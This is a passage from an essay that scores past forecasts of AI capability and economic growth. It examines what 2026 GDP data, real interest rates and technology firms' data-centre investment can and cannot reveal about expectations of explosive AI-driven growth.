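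Some non-economists also underestimated AI. Barnett and Besiroglu, who later argued for explosive growth, had bet on slower AI progress. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he hadn't noticed that trends already pointed to a loss. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal and conceded about a year later, in 2026.

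AI researchers as a group have also changed their minds. Two surveys, published in 2018 and 2022, gave median dates of around 2060 for AI outperforming people at every task. The survey by Grace and colleagues cited earlier gave 2047. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* likewise finds that forecasts of AGI have moved towards Aschenbrenner's date of 2027. This makes his date look less eccentric, but only the arrival of AGI would confirm it.

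*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a three-year bet about AI images. The blog's author announced in September 2022, three months into the bet, that he had won. Professional data labellers examined the pictures and disagreed. In June 2025, the official judge agreed that he had won.

### Technologists' predictions about growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has influenced Amodei and many others in the AI industry, made one of the few growth forecasts by a technologist that is old enough to score. In an essay from January 2001, he argued that information technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, compares this forecast with actual growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery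 from the pandemic.

Kurzweil's wording is somewhat unclear about when the faster growth should have started, so FAI's choice of 2002 is an interpretation. He was clearer about recessions, which he expected to be "shallow and short lived". Seven years later, the United States had its deepest recession since the 1930s.

In 2024, Kurzweil blamed the statistics, because GDP leaves out most of the value of free or very cheap digital products. He calculated that the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 was worth $287 billion. He is partly right, and Moll and Imas make a similar point about AI, but value that GDP leaves out can't make a forecast of GDP correct. FAI adds that if the benefits of AGI also come as free or very cheap products, they won't produce the tax revenue that some technologists expect will pay off the national debt.

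Kling, an economist, shared Kurzweil's hopes. Around 2005, he wrote that America's growing debt "will seem like a molehill by 2040". In one of his scenarios, income per person would grow more than fivefold by 2025, which would require growth of over 8% a year. It actually less than doubled. Kling didn't say this scenario was certain, and it's too early to judge his prediction about the debt, but he clearly expected too much despite his background in economics.

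Most of the AI industry's recent forecasts are not due yet. FAI quotes Elon Musk's prediction that double-digit growth would arrive "within 12 to 18 months" and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. Musk said this by early January 2026, so the 18-month deadline falls around the middle of 2027. An OpenAI employee known as Roon expects American growth above 5% in 2027. Bavarian's prediction of at least 20% is not due until 2032.

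### Growth so far

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), faster investment was one of the main reasons for the pickup. An annual rate of 4.3% means output rose about 1.1% during the quarter.

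Quarterly growth rates vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports rates of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares the latest figure with forecasts that growth will slow to 2.9% in the next quarter.

FAI fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 to find out which quarterly growth rates would be surprising. A single quarter of growth at a 10% annual rate would be well outside the model's 99% range, but one at 5% would be inside it. So 4.3% is compatible with an ordinary economy, and even Roon's forecast could come true without showing that AI had changed the trend.

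Investment in AI can also raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The figure is small because much of the money pays for imports. Furman considers the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

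### What a short record can show

Forecasting errors don't divide neatly between economists and technologists. Caplan, an economist, underestimated AI, and Kurzweil, a technologist, overestimated growth. But Barnett and Besiroglu also underestimated AI, Kling hoped for too much growth, and METR's economists were too optimistic about AI. Choosing only three of these people could easily make either side look bad.

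There are also too few cases to tell whether economists usually underestimate AI. Three underestimates in a row would be only about four times as likely if economists underestimated AI 80% of the time as if they did so half the time, even if the errors were independent. They rarely are, because most of the recent errors about capability come from the unexpectedly fast progress of language models, and everyone who forecasts American growth is forecasting the same economy.

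Claims about AI capabilities can also be tested sooner than claims about growth. A claim about an exam can be proved wrong in three months, while a claim about world output may take 20 years to test. The available results are therefore better evidence of who misjudged AI than of who is right about its effect on growth.

### Interest rates

Bond prices might reveal expectations about growth long before the growth happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the fact that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. They would rather spend more today, or borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise. In the simplest version,

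r = ρ + m + θ·g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, θ is their reluctance to let consumption vary, and g is expected growth. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and nobody fears extinction, growth of 2% goes with an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% would go with 31%.

Extinction has the same effect, because people who expect to die have no use for savings. A rise in long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expected either a boom or a disaster. Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth means larger profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, so share prices could rise or fall. Barnett's stakes in shares may therefore not keep their value as well as he hopes.

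Chow and colleagues tested the link using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But few of the inflation-linked bonds are more than 30 years old, the periods overlap, and none of the four countries came near explosive growth. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size at 30% growth.

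The biggest difficulty is uncertainty. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth or extinction will make $100 in 30 years practically worthless to them. They would then pay 20% less for a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, which raises its yearly return over that period by only about 0.7 percentage points. At a 50% chance, the increase is about 2.3 points.

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure of explosive growth, but they don't rule out a 20% chance, the break-even probability in Moll's bet. Government borrowing or changes in saving could easily move rates by 0.7 points for reasons unrelated to AI. Investors also may not have thought about explosive growth, in which case their bond purchases don't reflect any forecast of it.

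### Investment by technology firms

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer how much growth would justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which are all building data centres. Together, these firms invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. For 2027, Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion, about seven times as much as in 2022.

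Wachter and Wachter infer productivity from investment. In their model, a firm keeps adding equipment until the last dollar spent just pays for itself. If the equipment becomes twice as productive, the firm wants twice as much of it. Spending rises by more than the stock of equipment firms want, because they have to build the missing equipment quickly. After allowing for this, Wachter and Wachter conclude that the firms are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had risen about 2.7-fold.

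One such jump would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's ten-year total. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both jumps happen, GDP ends up as much as 58 points higher, and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

Most of the range from 5 to 58 points comes from those assumed 50% probabilities. The 50% is meant to represent maximum uncertainty, and the argument that firms have further jumps in mind relies on the AI industry's own forecasts. The investment figures support only the 5 points, and even that depends on the estimate for 2027, for which none of the five firms has published a spending plan.

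Their model also weakens the case for inferring growth from interest rates. Despite the chance of enormous booms, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, close to the 0.7 in the example above. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points, because the future is so uncertain.

The main objection to Wachter and Wachter's method is that firms can be wrong. Telecommunications companies invested about 1.5% of American GDP at the peak of the late-1990s boom, and several went bankrupt after building far more cable than their customers needed. AI investment is on course to reach 2.4% of GDP in 2026. A firm may also build data centres mainly to stop a rival from taking its customers, which can make sense for each firm even if they collectively lose money.

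The spending is also not independent of the forecasts it seems to support. Executives talk to AI researchers, and some executives believe what Amodei and Aschenbrenner say about growth. If they invest because of those beliefs, an economist who infers growth from their investment will partly be repeating the same forecasts.
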